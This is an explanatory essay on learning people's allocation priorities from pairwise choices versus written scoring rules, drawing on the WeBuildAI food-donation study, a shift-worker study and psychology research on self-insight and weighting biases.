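People have limited patience, so it makes sense to choose each question based on the answers so far. This is called *active learning*. One approach is to halve the set of weights that are still possible. In our example the weights add up to 1, so the only unknown is the closeness weight, which starts anywhere between 0 and 1. If the person picks A over B, the closeness weight must be above 0.6. The next pair should tie at 0.8, the middle of the remaining range. For example, one recipient could be 10 minutes nearer, while the other is in a district with a poverty rate 40 points higher. If the person picks the poorer district, the weight is between 0.6 and 0.8. A pair that ties at 0.7 (15 minutes against 35 points) halves the range again.

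The possible values of the six weights form a solid shape in five dimensions, and each answer removes part of it. Zilberstein and colleagues start with up to 30 questions that cut this shape near its middle, then switch to a slower method that is guaranteed to finish. In simulations with perfectly consistent answers, the first method alone needed up to about 50 questions, and the combination needed fewer. Asking 250 random questions was not enough to determine the weights.

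Strict halving assumes every answer is right. The person in our example would pick B over A 38% of the time, and a single such answer would permanently rule out their true closeness weight of 0.75. Bayesian methods avoid this by giving every possible set of weights a probability, which each answer raises or lowers but never reduces to zero.

Choosing the question with the least predictable answer also stops working once answers are noisy. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) examines volume removal, a popular robotics method that in effect chooses questions this way. The paper proves that a question with two identical options is ideal under this method, because either answer is equally likely, even though the answer reveals nothing. In practice, the method tends to produce pairs of options that are nearly equal and hard to judge.

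A better criterion is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the weights. Uncertainty about a yes-or-no answer can be measured in bits: 1 bit for a 50–50 chance, 0 for certainty. The expected gain from a question is

uncertainty about the answer now − average uncertainty about the answer if we knew the weights

Suppose two sets of weights are equally plausible: 3 for closeness and 1 for poverty, or the reverse. The table shows the gain from three questions.

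| Question | Chance of picking the first option under each set of weights | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Two identical recipients | 50% or 50% | 0 bits |
| A or B | 62% or 24% | 0.11 bits |
| Next door with no poverty, or an hour away with 60% | 88% or 12% | 0.47 bits |

The answers to the top and bottom questions are equally unpredictable, but in the bottom one the uncertainty comes from not knowing the person's priorities, and the answer helps to resolve it. Before every question, Flanigan and Si score 50 random pairs by this criterion and ask about the best one. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) compared the criterion with volume removal in simulations and in studies where people judged robots' movements. Learning was faster with this criterion, partly because people made fewer mistakes on the questions it selected.

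Some evidence also comes from people making allocation decisions. In *Deploying a Robust Active Preference Elicitation Algorithm on MTurk* (2023), online workers answered questions about how to assign scarce resources to COVID-19 patients. When the questions were well chosen rather than random, 21% more workers ended up with a policy they preferred.

Active learning's advantage over random questions depends on the model being roughly right. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tested this by simulating people who answered 5 to 50 questions about candidates with 3 to 15 features. When the weights stayed fixed and only the answers were noisy, the Bayesian method beat random questions after as few as 20 answers. When the weights varied from question to question, it had almost no advantage. If a simulated person weighing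 ten features changed priorities after 20 or 30 questions, active learning did no better than random questions in many cases and sometimes did worse, because it had chosen its earlier questions to suit the old priorities. Random questions are less efficient, but safer if a person may still be making up their mind.

### Do more flexible models help?

Unlike a weighted sum, a *decision tree* can reproduce a rule like "no trips over 45 minutes", because it sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions about their features. A *random forest* fits many trees, each to a random sample of the person's answers, and predicts the choice that most of the trees predict. It can pick up thresholds and exceptions that nobody has mentioned, but it needs more data and doesn't produce a short list of weights that the person can check.

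Cousins and colleagues compared such models on people's choices between kidney patients. They fitted a separate model to each person, using 70% of that person's answers, and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average accuracy on the test answers.

| | 15 people, about 383 answers each | 40 people, about 330 answers each | 5 simulated people, 1,000 answers each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum (logistic) | 90% | 89% | 85% |
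| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |

The simulated people really did use thresholds and other shortcuts, and even then the forest gained only two points from 700 training answers. For the real people it was four points worse than the weighted sum, with several times more data than the 50 to 100 answers most studies can hope for. (Cousins and colleagues' own models, which imitate human shortcuts, did at least as well as the weighted sum.)

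Language models haven't predicted people's answers better than the weighted sum either. Zilberstein and colleagues gave three language models the answers and written explanations of 13 participants. The best configuration predicted 79.2% of the new answers, compared with 82.3% for the weighted sum.

Flexibility reduces accuracy even more when each person gives only 40 to 50 answers. With seven features, adding squares and products increases the number of weights from 7 to 35, and going up to fourth powers increases it to 329. Lee and colleagues found that accuracy fell with each of these steps. They also knew that several participants favoured medium-sized organisations over both small and large ones, which a weighted sum of the features can't express. Adding squared terms captured this preference better but made the predictions slightly less accurate. With so few answers, choosing the model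 with the best held-out accuracy can mean choosing one that is known to misdescribe how the person thinks.

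## What happened when food-donation stakeholders built both models?

Held-out accuracy doesn't show whether a person would recognise their own view in a model, so Lee and colleagues asked people directly. In WeBuildAI, their food project with 412 Food Rescue, each participant wrote a rule and trained a comparison model, then picked the one that better represented their beliefs without knowing which was which. Ten of 15 people picked the comparison model, and on average it also predicted their answers slightly better. These results don't clearly show that learning from choices works better, because the study's design favoured the comparison model in several ways. One participant also rejected his comparison model even though it predicted his answers very well.

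### How each person built two models

The research took a year and began with 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one. They were the three employees who oversaw donation matching, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteer drivers and six people from donors such as schools and grocers. Eight left after the first session or two because their schedules or jobs changed. The 15 who finished included all three employees and five of the volunteers, but only two donors. Nearly all participants were white, and none was a client who eats the donated food. The team left clients out partly because pantries don't usually show where their food comes from, so clients knew little about the service.

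The features came from earlier interviews about what makes an allocation of donations fair. The team kept the considerations that stakeholders had mentioned most often and for which reliable data existed:

| Feature | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Travel time from the donor | 0 to 60 minutes or more |
| Clients the recipient serves each month | 0 to 1,000 |
| Access to healthy food in the clients' neighbourhood | normal, low or extremely low |
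| Median household income there | $0 to $100,000 or more |
| Poverty rate there | 0 to 60% |
| Weeks since the recipient's last donation | 1 to 12, or never |
| Donations to the recipient in the past three months | 0 to 12 |
| Type of donation | common (such as bread) or uncommon (such as meat) |

The two features about past donations let people express a concern for spreading the food around, even though each question was about a single donation. Flanigan and Si's main worry about comparisons is that, without such features, people find it hard to express a concern about the overall pattern of decisions through single cases. The type of donation, like the hot food in the earlier example, is the same for both candidates, so the team trained two comparison models for participants who cared about it, one for common donations and one for uncommon ones.

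In the first one-hour session, participants answered 40 to 50 questions about randomly generated pairs of recipients, thinking aloud as they chose. In the second session, they wrote a rule by assigning points to the values of each feature, using printed cards and notes. The examples they saw ran from 0 to 30 points, but they could use any range. They then tested the rule on three to five new pairs and adjusted it. The researchers had also tried hand-drawn decision trees, but these soon became too convoluted, so all the explicit rules in the study are points systems.

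Thirteen people then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their comparison models. One of them, a volunteer whom the study calls V1, had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones in the first session. (The codes start with V for volunteers, R for recipient organisations, F for food rescue staff and D for donors.) While writing the rule, V1 decided that size shouldn't matter, and then used the new questions to test that principle on concrete cases. Lee and colleagues wanted this back-and-forth, which they hoped would help people reach a stable view.

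Before the third session, everyone answered the same 50 new questions as a test. The researchers then showed each participant two models, labeled "Model X" and "Model Y", and said the participant had created both. Graphs showed how many points each model gave to each value of a feature, with both models scaled to the same maximum. A researcher went through every test question on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant, and worked out the scores on paper. Participants learned which model was which only after they had chosen between them.

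The labels didn't show where each model came from, but the graphs may have revealed it. Many people had assigned points in steps, while the comparison models used straight lines, so anyone who remembered their own steps could have recognized them in the graphs.

### Which model predicted people better?

The table shows the share of the 50 test answers that each model predicted correctly. It leaves out F1, who chose the comparison model but didn't answer the test questions.

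| Participant | Comparison model | Explicit rule | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| D2, school dining manager | 86% | 68% | +18 |
| D4, grocery store manager | 78% | 68% | +10 |
| F2, food rescue staff | 92% | 68% | +24 |
| F3, food rescue staff | 92% | 86% | +6 |
| R1, human services manager | 90% | 80% | +10 |
| R2, shelter and pantry director | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| R3, food pantry employee | 78% | 70% | +8 |
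| R5, food pantry employee | 94% | 92% | +2 |
| R7, meal delivery manager | 74% | 74% | 0 |
| V1, volunteer | 90% | 76% | +14 |
| V3, volunteer | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| V4, volunteer couple | 78% | 82% | −4 |
| V5, volunteer | 56% | 80% | −24 |
| V6, volunteer | 68% | 88% | −20 |
| Average | 83% | 78% | +5 |

On average, the comparison models predicted about 41 of the 50 answers and the rules about 39. The comparison model did better for ten people and the rule for three, with one tie. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in eleven, so this is weak evidence that comparison models are generally more accurate. Lee and colleagues also decline to generalize about accuracy from so few people.

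Without two people, V5 and V6, the average advantage of the comparison models would be nine points instead of five. V5's comparison model was hardly better than a coin toss, and V6's was also poor. Lee and colleagues found that comparison models tended to be inaccurate for people who said they had applied their principles inconsistently. But V5 can't have answered the test questions haphazardly, because V5's own rule predicted 40 of the 50 answers. Perhaps V5 was less consistent in the training answers, or counted some feature in a way that a straight line can't represent. Either way, the rule captured something about V5 that the algorithm missed, even though the algorithm had trained on the same kind of question.

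### Why did people choose the model they chose?

With only 15 people, a ten-to-five split is not strong evidence of a general preference either. If everyone had chosen by coin toss, a split at least that uneven would occur about 30% of the time. The reasons people gave are more informative.

All but one stakeholder said the most important thing was how closely each model represented their beliefs. Many of those who picked the comparison model had built it last, so it reflected their current thinking. Others felt it balanced the features with more nuance, and some preferred its smooth lines to the steps in their own rules.

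Four of the five people who picked their rule said that it was better at weighing everything that mattered to them and ignoring what didn't. Some comparison models had learned patterns that their owners rejected, such as giving an organisation more points the larger it was. Kahng (2021), in *Computational Perspectives on Democracy*, a thesis by a member of the team, reports that several participants preferred medium-sized organisations because they thought one carload of food suited organisations of that size best. Someone writing a rule can give the most points to the middle of the range, which a plain weighted sum can't do.

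Of the five participants who kept their rules, at least two chose a rule that predicted no better than their comparison model, since the rule predicted better for only three participants overall.

One of them was R2, the director of a shelter and food pantry. His comparison model predicted 45 of his 50 answers and his rule only 38. He still picked the rule, because he trusted the reflection that had gone into it and didn't trust his answers to the individual questions or a model built from them. He thought a policy should rest on principles instead of case-by-case decisions, and he wanted to write a rule and accept whatever followed from it. On this view, the 12 answers his rule failed to predict are more likely to be his mistakes than signs of a fault in the rule. A higher accuracy score couldn't have persuaded him, because accuracy measures agreement with the answers he distrusted.

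F3, who made matching decisions for the charity, showed the opposite pattern. Her rule favoured features related to need, such as income and poverty. But the comparisons reminded her of decisions she made at work, and she focused on practical matters like travel time when answering them. She is the closest real match for the person in our example, whose rule sends the food to B but whose choices send it to A.

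When F3 compared the two models, she explained that she had written the rule with an ideal way of matching donations in mind. She liked the rule as a way to push herself beyond her operational habits. She still picked the comparison model because she considered travel time and the date of the last donation most important in practice.

By "in practice", F3 may have meant that a charity that depends on volunteers ought to keep their trips short, which is a moral judgement that takes the facts into account. Or she may have been describing how the charity already worked. Lee and colleagues found that the staff as a group weighted travel time and the last donation much more heavily than the other features, while the other groups weighted the features more evenly. The staff had also commonly assumed that volunteers cared most about short trips. F2 began to doubt this when she saw the volunteers'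 models, some of which gave recipients' needs as much weight as travel time: "Maybe [volunteers] don't care as much." If F3 had made the same assumption, some of the weight in her comparison model came from a belief about volunteers that she might have given up once she saw the evidence.

F3's two models had different priorities, but they correctly predicted 46 and 43 of her 50 answers. Each question had only two options, so the models could disagree only when one of them was wrong. They were wrong 4 and 7 times, so they disagreed on at most 11 questions. In randomly generated pairs, one recipient is often ahead on most of the features, and any sensible model selects it. Two models can therefore both score well and still differ on many of the cases that people argue about, where the needier recipient is further away.

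Many other participants found the comparisons emotional because they imagined real organisations. V1 called writing a scoring rule "robotic", and R3 found it easier than the comparisons because it took the emotion out of the decision. Lee and colleagues suggest that writing rules may have encouraged more abstract and idealistic thinking, while the comparisons kept participants aware of feelings and practical constraints.

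### What the design cannot settle

The biggest problem is the order of the steps. Participants answered comparisons, wrote a rule, and then in most cases answered more comparisons, but they couldn't revise the rule afterward. Someone whose views had changed since the second session would naturally prefer the more recent model, whichever kind it was. A fairer study would randomly assign half the participants to finish with the rule.

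Rule-writing may also have improved the retrained models, because people answered the extra questions after spending an hour working out how much each feature should count. V1, for example, had already decided to ignore size. The study therefore doesn't show how many people would have preferred a comparison model they had trained without ever writing a rule.

The test also favoured the comparison models because it used the same kind of question as their training. If that format makes someone focus on daily operations, as it did with F3, the focus will affect both their training answers and their test answers. A comparison model that learns this focus will then score higher, and a rule that omits it will score lower, even if the person wouldn't endorse the focus on reflection.

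The accuracy scores and the participants' preferences are also not independent evidence, because participants picked a model after a researcher had shown them how both models did on the test questions. Some may have taken a high score as a sign that the model reflected their thinking, although R2 clearly didn't take it that way.

Kahng points out another weakness, which affects both the training and the test. Participants had to pick one recipient in every pair and couldn't say how strongly they preferred it, if at all, so a near-tie counted as much as an obvious choice. With 50 questions per person, most of the individual differences in accuracy amount to a few answers, some of which may have been near-ties.

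### What became of the food algorithm?

The team combined the models' rankings for each donation using the Borda count, which gives a recipient one point for every other recipient that a model ranks below it. They weighted the votes by the participants' views about who should have more say, which gave staff 46% of the vote, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Lee and colleagues then simulated the vote on 1,760 donations from 2018. The half of the organisations that received the least would have got about 20% of the donations, compared with about 5% under the human dispatchers. The median poverty rate in the recipients' districts would have risen from 18.3% to 21.6%, while the median trip would have fallen from 6.15 miles to 5.5. Fairness and efficiency could both improve partly because the dispatchers tended to pick organisations they had recently given food to, since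 those came to mind, rather than deliberately trading fairness for efficiency. The simulation used a mixture of comparison models and written rules, so it can't show which kind would have produced better allocations.

The vote probably never guided real deliveries. The researchers built a working interface that recommended twelve recipients and left the final decision to a dispatcher, and in 2019 they described a field trial as their next step. Kahng still called it the next step in 2021. Another team member, Procaccia (2026), presents the same results on historical data in the Harvard lecture *Social Choice and AI* and mentions no trial.

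*RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool based on a language model that has sorted volunteers' feedback at 412 Food Rescue since May 2025 and suggests which donors and recipients the staff should contact. It doesn't choose who gets the food. The heavy workload that motivated the original project remains. The 2018 simulation included 380 eligible recipients, and an organiser told Raman and colleagues that the charity now has 800 recipients and 500 donors, too many to keep up with.

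### Shift workers judge who should get the hours

Lee, Nigam and colleagues (2021), in *Participatory Algorithmic Management*, offered a similar choice to 25 shift workers, most of them in fast food and retail. Each worker built models of their preferences for their own schedule and of their judgements about the fairest way to assign a shift that several workers could take. The features for the fairness models included reliability, performance, seniority and having received fewer hours than requested.

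For each question, workers rated how important the features were. They then answered an average of 28 comparisons about schedules and 34 about fairness, and an algorithm learned weights from their choices. Finally, they saw the stated and learned weights together and picked the set that represented them better.

| | Schedule preferences | Fairness judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who picked the learned weights | 15 of 25 | 21 of 25 |
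| Average accuracy of the learned model | 56% | 84% |

The learned models predicted workers' schedule preferences little better than chance, yet most workers still preferred them to their own ratings. Lee and colleagues report that workers paid more attention to the models' weights than to their accuracy, and judged whether the weights fitted their preferences. R2, by contrast, had rejected a model that predicted him well. Researchers therefore can't infer whether someone endorses a model from how well it predicts their choices, or the reverse.

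The 21-to-4 result for fairness is much more lopsided than the result for food, but it came from a less even comparison. The shift workers knew which weights were their own ratings, and the learned weights again came last in the sequence. Most importantly, the alternative was only a set of importance ratings, which the workers had no chance to improve. Participants in the food project had assigned points to particular values, tried their rules on concrete cases and revised them. The fairness result suggests that people prefer learned weights to a quick first guess, but it doesn't show that they would prefer them to a carefully written rule.

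On the fairness question, reliability and performance had lower weights after the comparisons than in the workers' initial ratings, although they remained the most important features. Some considerations of need therefore became relatively more important. One worker, W4, first thought performance was really important, but came to think that the number of hours people had already been given probably mattered a little more.

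F3's choices had shifted in the opposite direction, away from need and towards convenience, so concrete cases don't always make people less idealistic. They may draw attention to whatever a person overlooked when thinking in general terms, such as the daily work of delivering food for F3 and a colleague who was short of hours for W4. The evidence for the workers' shift is limited because the analysis concentrated on people who had picked the learned weights, and the researchers had to convert the importance ratings to the same scale as the weights to compare them.

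Some workers changed their minds a lot. W19 initially cared most about her total hours and about working the same number of days each week. In the model learned from her choices, working only on weekdays ranked first and total hours ranked second to last. When she saw the two sets of weights side by side, she agreed with the model's weights. For many other workers, the weight on total hours hardly changed. Lee and colleagues think this is because hours determine pay, so most workers already had a firm view about them. If that is right, a person's rule and choices should differ most on questions they haven't thought much about.

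## Why do people weigh things differently in rules than in choices?

Some of the gap between a person's rule and their choices is ordinary error. A few dozen answers give only a rough estimate of the weights, and people change their minds between sessions. But F3, the charity employee whose rule favoured need and whose choices favoured short trips, said the two tasks had made her think about different things. Psychologists know several ways this can happen, but they have mostly studied them in decisions about schools, homes, jobs or medical treatments, and rarely in the allocation of a scarce good. An effect well established elsewhere may therefore be weak in allocation decisions, or may produce a gap in the opposite direction from F3's.

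### Do people know what sways their choices?

Perhaps people can't write an accurate rule because they don't know what drives their choices. Psychologists can check this with a method called *policy capturing*. They show someone many cases described by the same features, record their judgement of each, and use regression to find the weights that best reproduce the judgements. They also ask the person to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, and compare these estimates with the inferred weights.

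In *Analyzing the Use of Information in Investment Decision Making* (1972), Slovic, Fleissner and Bauman compared the weights stockbrokers said they used with the weights inferred from their judgments. The two matched only imperfectly, and the match tended to be worse for brokers who had been in the business longer. The sample was small, and the researchers asked readers to treat the experiment as an illustration of the method. Doubts about introspection soon became more general. *Behavioral Decision Theory* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1977) describes six experiments that the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson used to argue that people are unaware of the factors that affect their judgments.

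Cash and Oppenheimer (2024), in *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, tested how well people know what influences their choice of school. Participants chose between three hypothetical high schools 14 times. The schools differed on seven attributes, such as graduation rate and average test scores. Participants then said what percentage of their decisions had depended on each attribute. The average correlation between these stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices ranged from 0.34 to 0.54 across four studies. Parents of teenagers did about as well as a general sample, although they had more reason to have thought about schools.

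Fourteen choices can't reveal anybody's weights exactly, so even people who followed their stated weights perfectly would not show a correlation of 1 between stated and inferred weights. When Cash and Oppenheimer simulated such people, the correlation was only about 0.79. Real participants' correlations were clearly lower, so measurement error explains only part of the mismatch. In 16% to 21% of the choices, a model using a person's stated weights would have picked a different school from a model using their inferred weights.

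A more recent study, *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025), found that people reported their weights much more accurately. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films, each described by nine attributes, and then reported the weights they had used. Their reported weights correlated with the weights inferred from their choices, with average correlations of 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 in a study of films. About half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report. Without those people, the averages for homes were still 0.75 and 0.82.

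Participants could have inferred their weights from remembered choices, as an outsider might. To test this, Morris and colleagues showed each participant's choices to an observer, who earned a bonus for reporting that participant's weights accurately. The observers were less accurate than the participants, even though the participants had no such bonus. People therefore seem to know something about their choices that can't be inferred from the choices alone. This would have surprised most specialists. The 147 decision scientists the team asked to predict the correlation for homes guessed 0.44 on average, and senior faculty guessed lower.

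These results differ so much from those for schools partly because 100 choices give a much better estimate of a person's weights than 14 do. Morris and colleagues also allowed for shortcuts, such as considering only one attribute or counting how many attributes favour each option. Only 40% of their participants weighed all the attributes as a plain weighted sum assumes. Earlier researchers had assumed that everyone did, so they may have inferred the wrong weights and then blamed people for not reporting them.

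The correlations also measure different things. Cash and Oppenheimer tested, one attribute at a time, whether the people who claimed to give it more weight than others really did. Morris and colleagues tested whether each person could tell their own important attributes from their unimportant ones. Making that distinction is usually easier, but it is closer to what someone needs to know to write a rule.

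Inferring the weights of many attributes from few choices can make people seem less aware of their priorities than they are. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people each make 27 choices between foods with nine attributes. Only 12.9% of them ranked first the attribute that mattered most in their choices. Farber concludes that people have limited awareness of their reasons. But random matches would occur about 11% of the time, and 27 choices are too few to reliably identify a person's top attribute out of nine, so the low figure may reflect noisy estimates more than poor introspection.

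People may also know their weights without being able to put numbers on them. In 1989, and again in *The assessment of self-insight in judgment policies* (1992), Barbara Reilly and Michael Doherty found that many students could pick out their own inferred weights from a set that included other people's, even though research had usually found that people described their weights poorly. Choosing between "Model X" and "Model Y" in the food project was a similar task, so participants may have drawn on knowledge they couldn't have expressed as points.

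*Measuring Doctors' Self-insight into their Treatment Decisions* reports a test in which 32 British family doctors tried to pick out their own prescribing policies from among their colleagues'. They were no better at identifying the policies they had stated than the ones researchers had inferred from their decisions. A doctor's failure to recognise an inferred policy therefore doesn't show that it is wrong, since the doctor may not recognise the policy they stated either.

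There are reasons to expect people to have less insight into how they make allocation decisions than into how they choose homes. Morris and colleagues point out that in choices about other people, participants may be motivated to stay ignorant of their social biases, or reluctant to admit them. A volunteer who favours pantries that resemble their own church might not notice this preference or might not admit it. Morris and colleagues also told their participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, which may have increased their self-insight.

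But people who understand their own choices perfectly could still write rules that don't match them. These studies all asked people to describe choices they had already made, whereas the food project asked people to write a rule for how donations *should* be matched. Someone can know that they tend to favour nearby recipients and still write a rule that doesn't. F3 could explain how and why her two models differed, so lack of insight is a poor explanation in her case. It fits W19 better, the shift worker who rated total hours among her top concerns and then agreed with a model that put them second to last, though she may have changed her mind while answering the questions.

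Limited self-insight also doesn't explain the direction of the gap. Someone who misjudges their own weights could overstate the importance of travel time as easily as that of poverty. To explain why people give need more weight in rules, we have to find a cause that affects some features more than others.

### Does choosing favour the most important feature?

One candidate is the form of the answer. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic, in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, first published in 1988, asked people about two road safety programmes for Israel, where about 600 people a year were dying in traffic accidents:

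| | Expected casualties per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Programme X | 500 | $55 million |
| Programme Y | 570 | $12 million |

Programme X costs $43 million more than the other programme and prevents 70 more casualties, or about $614,000 per additional casualty prevented. When people simply chose between the two, 67% picked X.

Other participants saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programmes equally good, a task called *matching*. If the missing number is X's cost and someone writes $40 million, they are willing to pay $28 million more than Y costs to prevent 70 casualties, or $400,000 each. At its real price of $55 million, X is too expensive for them, so they ought to choose Y. Only 4% of the people who did the matching task gave answers that favoured X.

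Tversky and colleagues call this the *prominence effect*, meaning that the more important attribute counts for more in choice than in matching. They argue that people who have to choose look for a reason, and "it saves more lives" is a good one that requires no arithmetic. In matching, people have to give a number, so they must think about how much of one attribute they would trade for the other.

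Nobody in the food project did a matching task, so we need to know whether assigning points is more like matching or choosing. In *Strategy Compatibility, Scale Compatibility, and the Prominence Effect*, people favoured the option that was better on the most important attribute more often when they chose, or said how strongly they preferred one option, than when they matched options or put a monetary value on them. Ratings on a scale gave results in between. The paper concludes that the most important attribute generally counts for more in qualitative tasks than in quantitative ones. Assigning points is quantitative, so it should resemble matching or rating more than choosing.

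If so, the prominence effect predicts that a person's most important feature will count for more in their choices than in their rule. For example, someone who cares most about poverty might say that recipient A would have as strong a claim as recipient B if the poverty rate in A's district were 10%. The actual rate is 15%, so by that answer A should get the food. But when asked to choose between the two, the same person may pick B because B's district is much poorer.

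F3 showed the reverse pattern, giving need more weight in her rule and travel time more weight in her choices. The prominence effect can explain this only if travel time was her most important feature all along, which some evidence supports. In interviews before the food project, stakeholders mentioned distance more often than any other factor, and Lee and colleagues report that it was among the top three factors in every stakeholder group's average model. F3 also said in the end that travel time was one of the two things that mattered most in practice.

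But we can't infer which feature was prominent from her choices, or from what she said after seeing both models, and then use its prominence to explain those choices. Her rule put need first, and it was the only statement of her priorities that didn't depend on the comparison model. To test the explanation properly, researchers would have to ask people, before either task, which feature matters most to them and then check whether it gains weight in their choices.

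The shift workers' answers come closest to such a test, because they rated the features before making any comparisons. On the fairness question, the two most important features, reliability and performance, had less weight in the comparisons than in the ratings, whereas the prominence effect would have given them more. A different way of converting the ratings into weights could give a different result, but neither project shows the effect where one would expect it.

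The tasks may be part of the reason. The road safety problem has two attributes, one clearly more important than the other, and neither programme is obviously better. Prominence can have the most effect in close cases like this, where one obvious principle is at stake, such as a conflict between the nearest pantry and the neediest one. The food project's random pairs included few such cases.

### When the range changes and the weight doesn't

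A person's rule can also differ from their choices because they have different ranges in mind from those the formula uses. For example, someone might write the earlier rule, which gives up to 10 points for closeness and 20 for poverty. Under that rule, one percentage point of poverty makes up for two minutes of driving.

Now suppose the charity works only in districts with poverty rates between 10% and 30%, so that the poorest of these gets the full points and the least poor gets none. The range has shrunk from 60 percentage points to 20. If the person's values haven't changed, the maximum for poverty should fall by two thirds, from 20 points to 6.7. If they still say 20, because poverty still seems twice as important as distance, each percentage point of poverty is worth one point and makes up for six minutes of driving. The rule then gives poverty three times as much influence as the person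 intended.

This can change who gets the food. For example, one recipient in the smaller area might be 10 minutes away with a poverty rate of 15%, and another 25 minutes away with a rate of 20%. By the person's real exchange rate, the 5 extra percentage points of poverty make up for only 10 of the 15 extra minutes, so the nearer recipient should get the food. But the food goes to the needier recipient under the rule they wrote, which counts 5 points as making up for 30 minutes.

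A comparison model doesn't have this problem, because it learns from choices between recipients with actual travel times and poverty rates. If the person trades off travel time and poverty at the same rate as before, the weight of poverty over its full range falls by two thirds without anybody adjusting it. The learned model then sends the food to the nearer recipient, while the written rule sends it to the needier one. The person's values haven't changed, even though the results look just as they would if an idealist had written the rule and a pragmatist had made the choices.

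People often take too little account of an attribute's range when they weight it. In 1993, Rüdiger von Nitzsch and Martin Weber varied the ranges of attributes and found that people adjusted their stated weights far too little. In 1995, Gregory Fischer compared several ways of asking for weights and found that people were least sensitive to the range when they directly rated each attribute's importance. They were more sensitive when the question made them think about specific changes, as swing weighting does. People seem to have a general sense of how important poverty or distance is, and they report it regardless of the range they are shown.

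Range neglect may also explain some of the apparent lack of self-insight in the school study. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated an attribute's inferred weight by dividing the difference in value between its best and worst levels in the survey by the sum of these differences for all attributes. A narrower range of test scores would therefore have reduced their inferred weight, even for a parent who cared about them just as much. Parents who reported how important test scores were to them in general would then have seemed mistaken about their own choices. The simulations don't correct for this, because the simulated people applied the stated weights to the levels in the survey, as if everyone had had those ranges in mind.

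In allocation, the risk depends on how people state their weights. The shift workers rated the importance of features such as seniority, so their answers could easily have reflected a general sense of importance. The food project protected people better, because anyone who gave poverty too many points could notice when testing the rule on actual pairs. The travel times and poverty rates also had the same ranges in both tasks. Range neglect could still have affected some of the rules, for example if a participant set a maximum for each feature and then divided it up. But it probably isn't the main reason for a gap as large as F3's, and it doesn't explain why she described her rule as an ideal.

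### Thinking about recipients in general or in particular

F3's own account fits better with the suggestion that writing a rule makes people think more abstractly. Lee and colleagues link this suggestion to *construal level theory*, which the psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope developed. According to the theory, people think about distant things in terms of general purposes and about near things in terms of practical details. An event can be distant because it is far away in time or space, happens to strangers, or is only hypothetical.

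In an early experiment that Liberman and Trope published in 1998, students chose between assignments that differed in interest and difficulty. Interest mattered more when the assignment was far in the future, and difficulty mattered more when it was due soon. For a food charity, helping people in need is the purpose and a short drive is a practical detail. If the same pattern holds, someone writing a rule for all future donations will emphasise need, while someone picturing a driver taking bread to a particular pantry will emphasise travel time. This is the only explanation so far that predicts the direction of F3's gap without assuming anything about her priorities.

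The theory's evidence is weaker than it once seemed. In 2015, Courtney Soderberg and colleagues combined 267 experiments and found a medium-sized effect of distance on how abstractly people think. But journals publish positive results more readily than negative ones. When Maximilian Maier and colleagues corrected for this in a 2022 reanalysis of the literature, they concluded that earlier work had substantially overestimated both the size of the effects and the strength of the evidence.

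The evidence on moral judgements is especially mixed. Earlier experiments suggested that people judge wrongs more harshly, and good deeds more favourably, when the acts are distant. In 2014, Iris Žeželj and Biljana Jokić reported four large replications. Distance in time made no systematic difference. Social distance had the predicted effect, but putting people directly into an abstract or concrete frame of mind had the opposite effect to the one predicted. The last result is the most relevant here, because writing a rule is supposed to affect judgements by making people think abstractly.

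Philosophers have found a more specific difference in how people answer abstract and concrete questions about who deserves what. In *Is Desert in the Details?* (2011), Christopher Freiman and Shaun Nichols asked some people whether those who earn more than others solely because of genetic advantages deserve the extra money. Others read about two jazz singers, Amy and Beth, who practise equally hard. Beth has a better voice solely because of her genes, so she attracts bigger audiences and earns more. The first group tended to say that the extra money was not deserved, while the second tended to say that Beth deserved hers.

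Similarly, when allocating food, a person may reject an advantage in principle but accept it in a particular case. They may agree that being near a rich suburb shouldn't get a pantry more food, but find this less convincing when the pantry is ten minutes away and its clients need food too. But the story of Amy and Beth, besides being more concrete than the general question, adds that Beth practises hard and that audiences choose to hear her. Either fact could count as a reason for her to earn more. If these facts matter to people, their answers about the story are better informed than their general answers, and the difference between the two has little to do with abstraction itself.

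The food project's comparisons described each recipient as a list of numbers and categories, without names or stories. These were not much more concrete than the cards people used to write their rules. Participants supplied the details themselves by thinking of organisations and deliveries they knew. A dispatcher, who arranges deliveries every day, would remember different things from a pantry worker. Comparisons may therefore have changed how people weighed things in different ways for different people. This would also fit the shift worker W4, who gave more weight to colleagues' lack of hours after considering specific cases.

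Memory can distort such cases, too. In a review, Slovic and colleagues describe *availability*, the tendency to judge something as frequent because examples come to mind easily. They also mention research by Nisbett and Eugene Borgida in which concrete information about a single case could matter much more to people than abstract statistics. F3's colleague F2 began to doubt that volunteers cared so much about short trips, and suggested a reason for the impression, "I think you end up hearing from the people who care." Drivers who don't mind a long trip have no reason to call. If staff remember the complaints when they compare recipients, they will weigh travel time heavily, even if most volunteers would happily drive further.

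This is a plausible account of why need got less weight in F3's comparisons, and it doesn't depend on construal level theory. Nobody has tested either idea in an allocation study. Lee and colleagues based their suggestion on participants' comments, and everyone in the project did the tasks in the same order. They could have tested the suggestion by asking half of the participants to picture real pantries while writing their rules. If concrete thinking caused the difference, those participants' rules should have been closer to their choices.

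### Rating health and deciding whom to treat

Health economists have found an even larger conflict between two ways of asking about values. To compare treatments, they often ask people to rate states of health from 0 (death) to 100 (full health). If someone rates life with a painful knee at 95, curing the knee gains 5 points, while restoring a dying patient to full health gains 100. A planner who adds up these gains will conclude that curing 20 painful knees is as good as saving one life, if the benefits last equally long.

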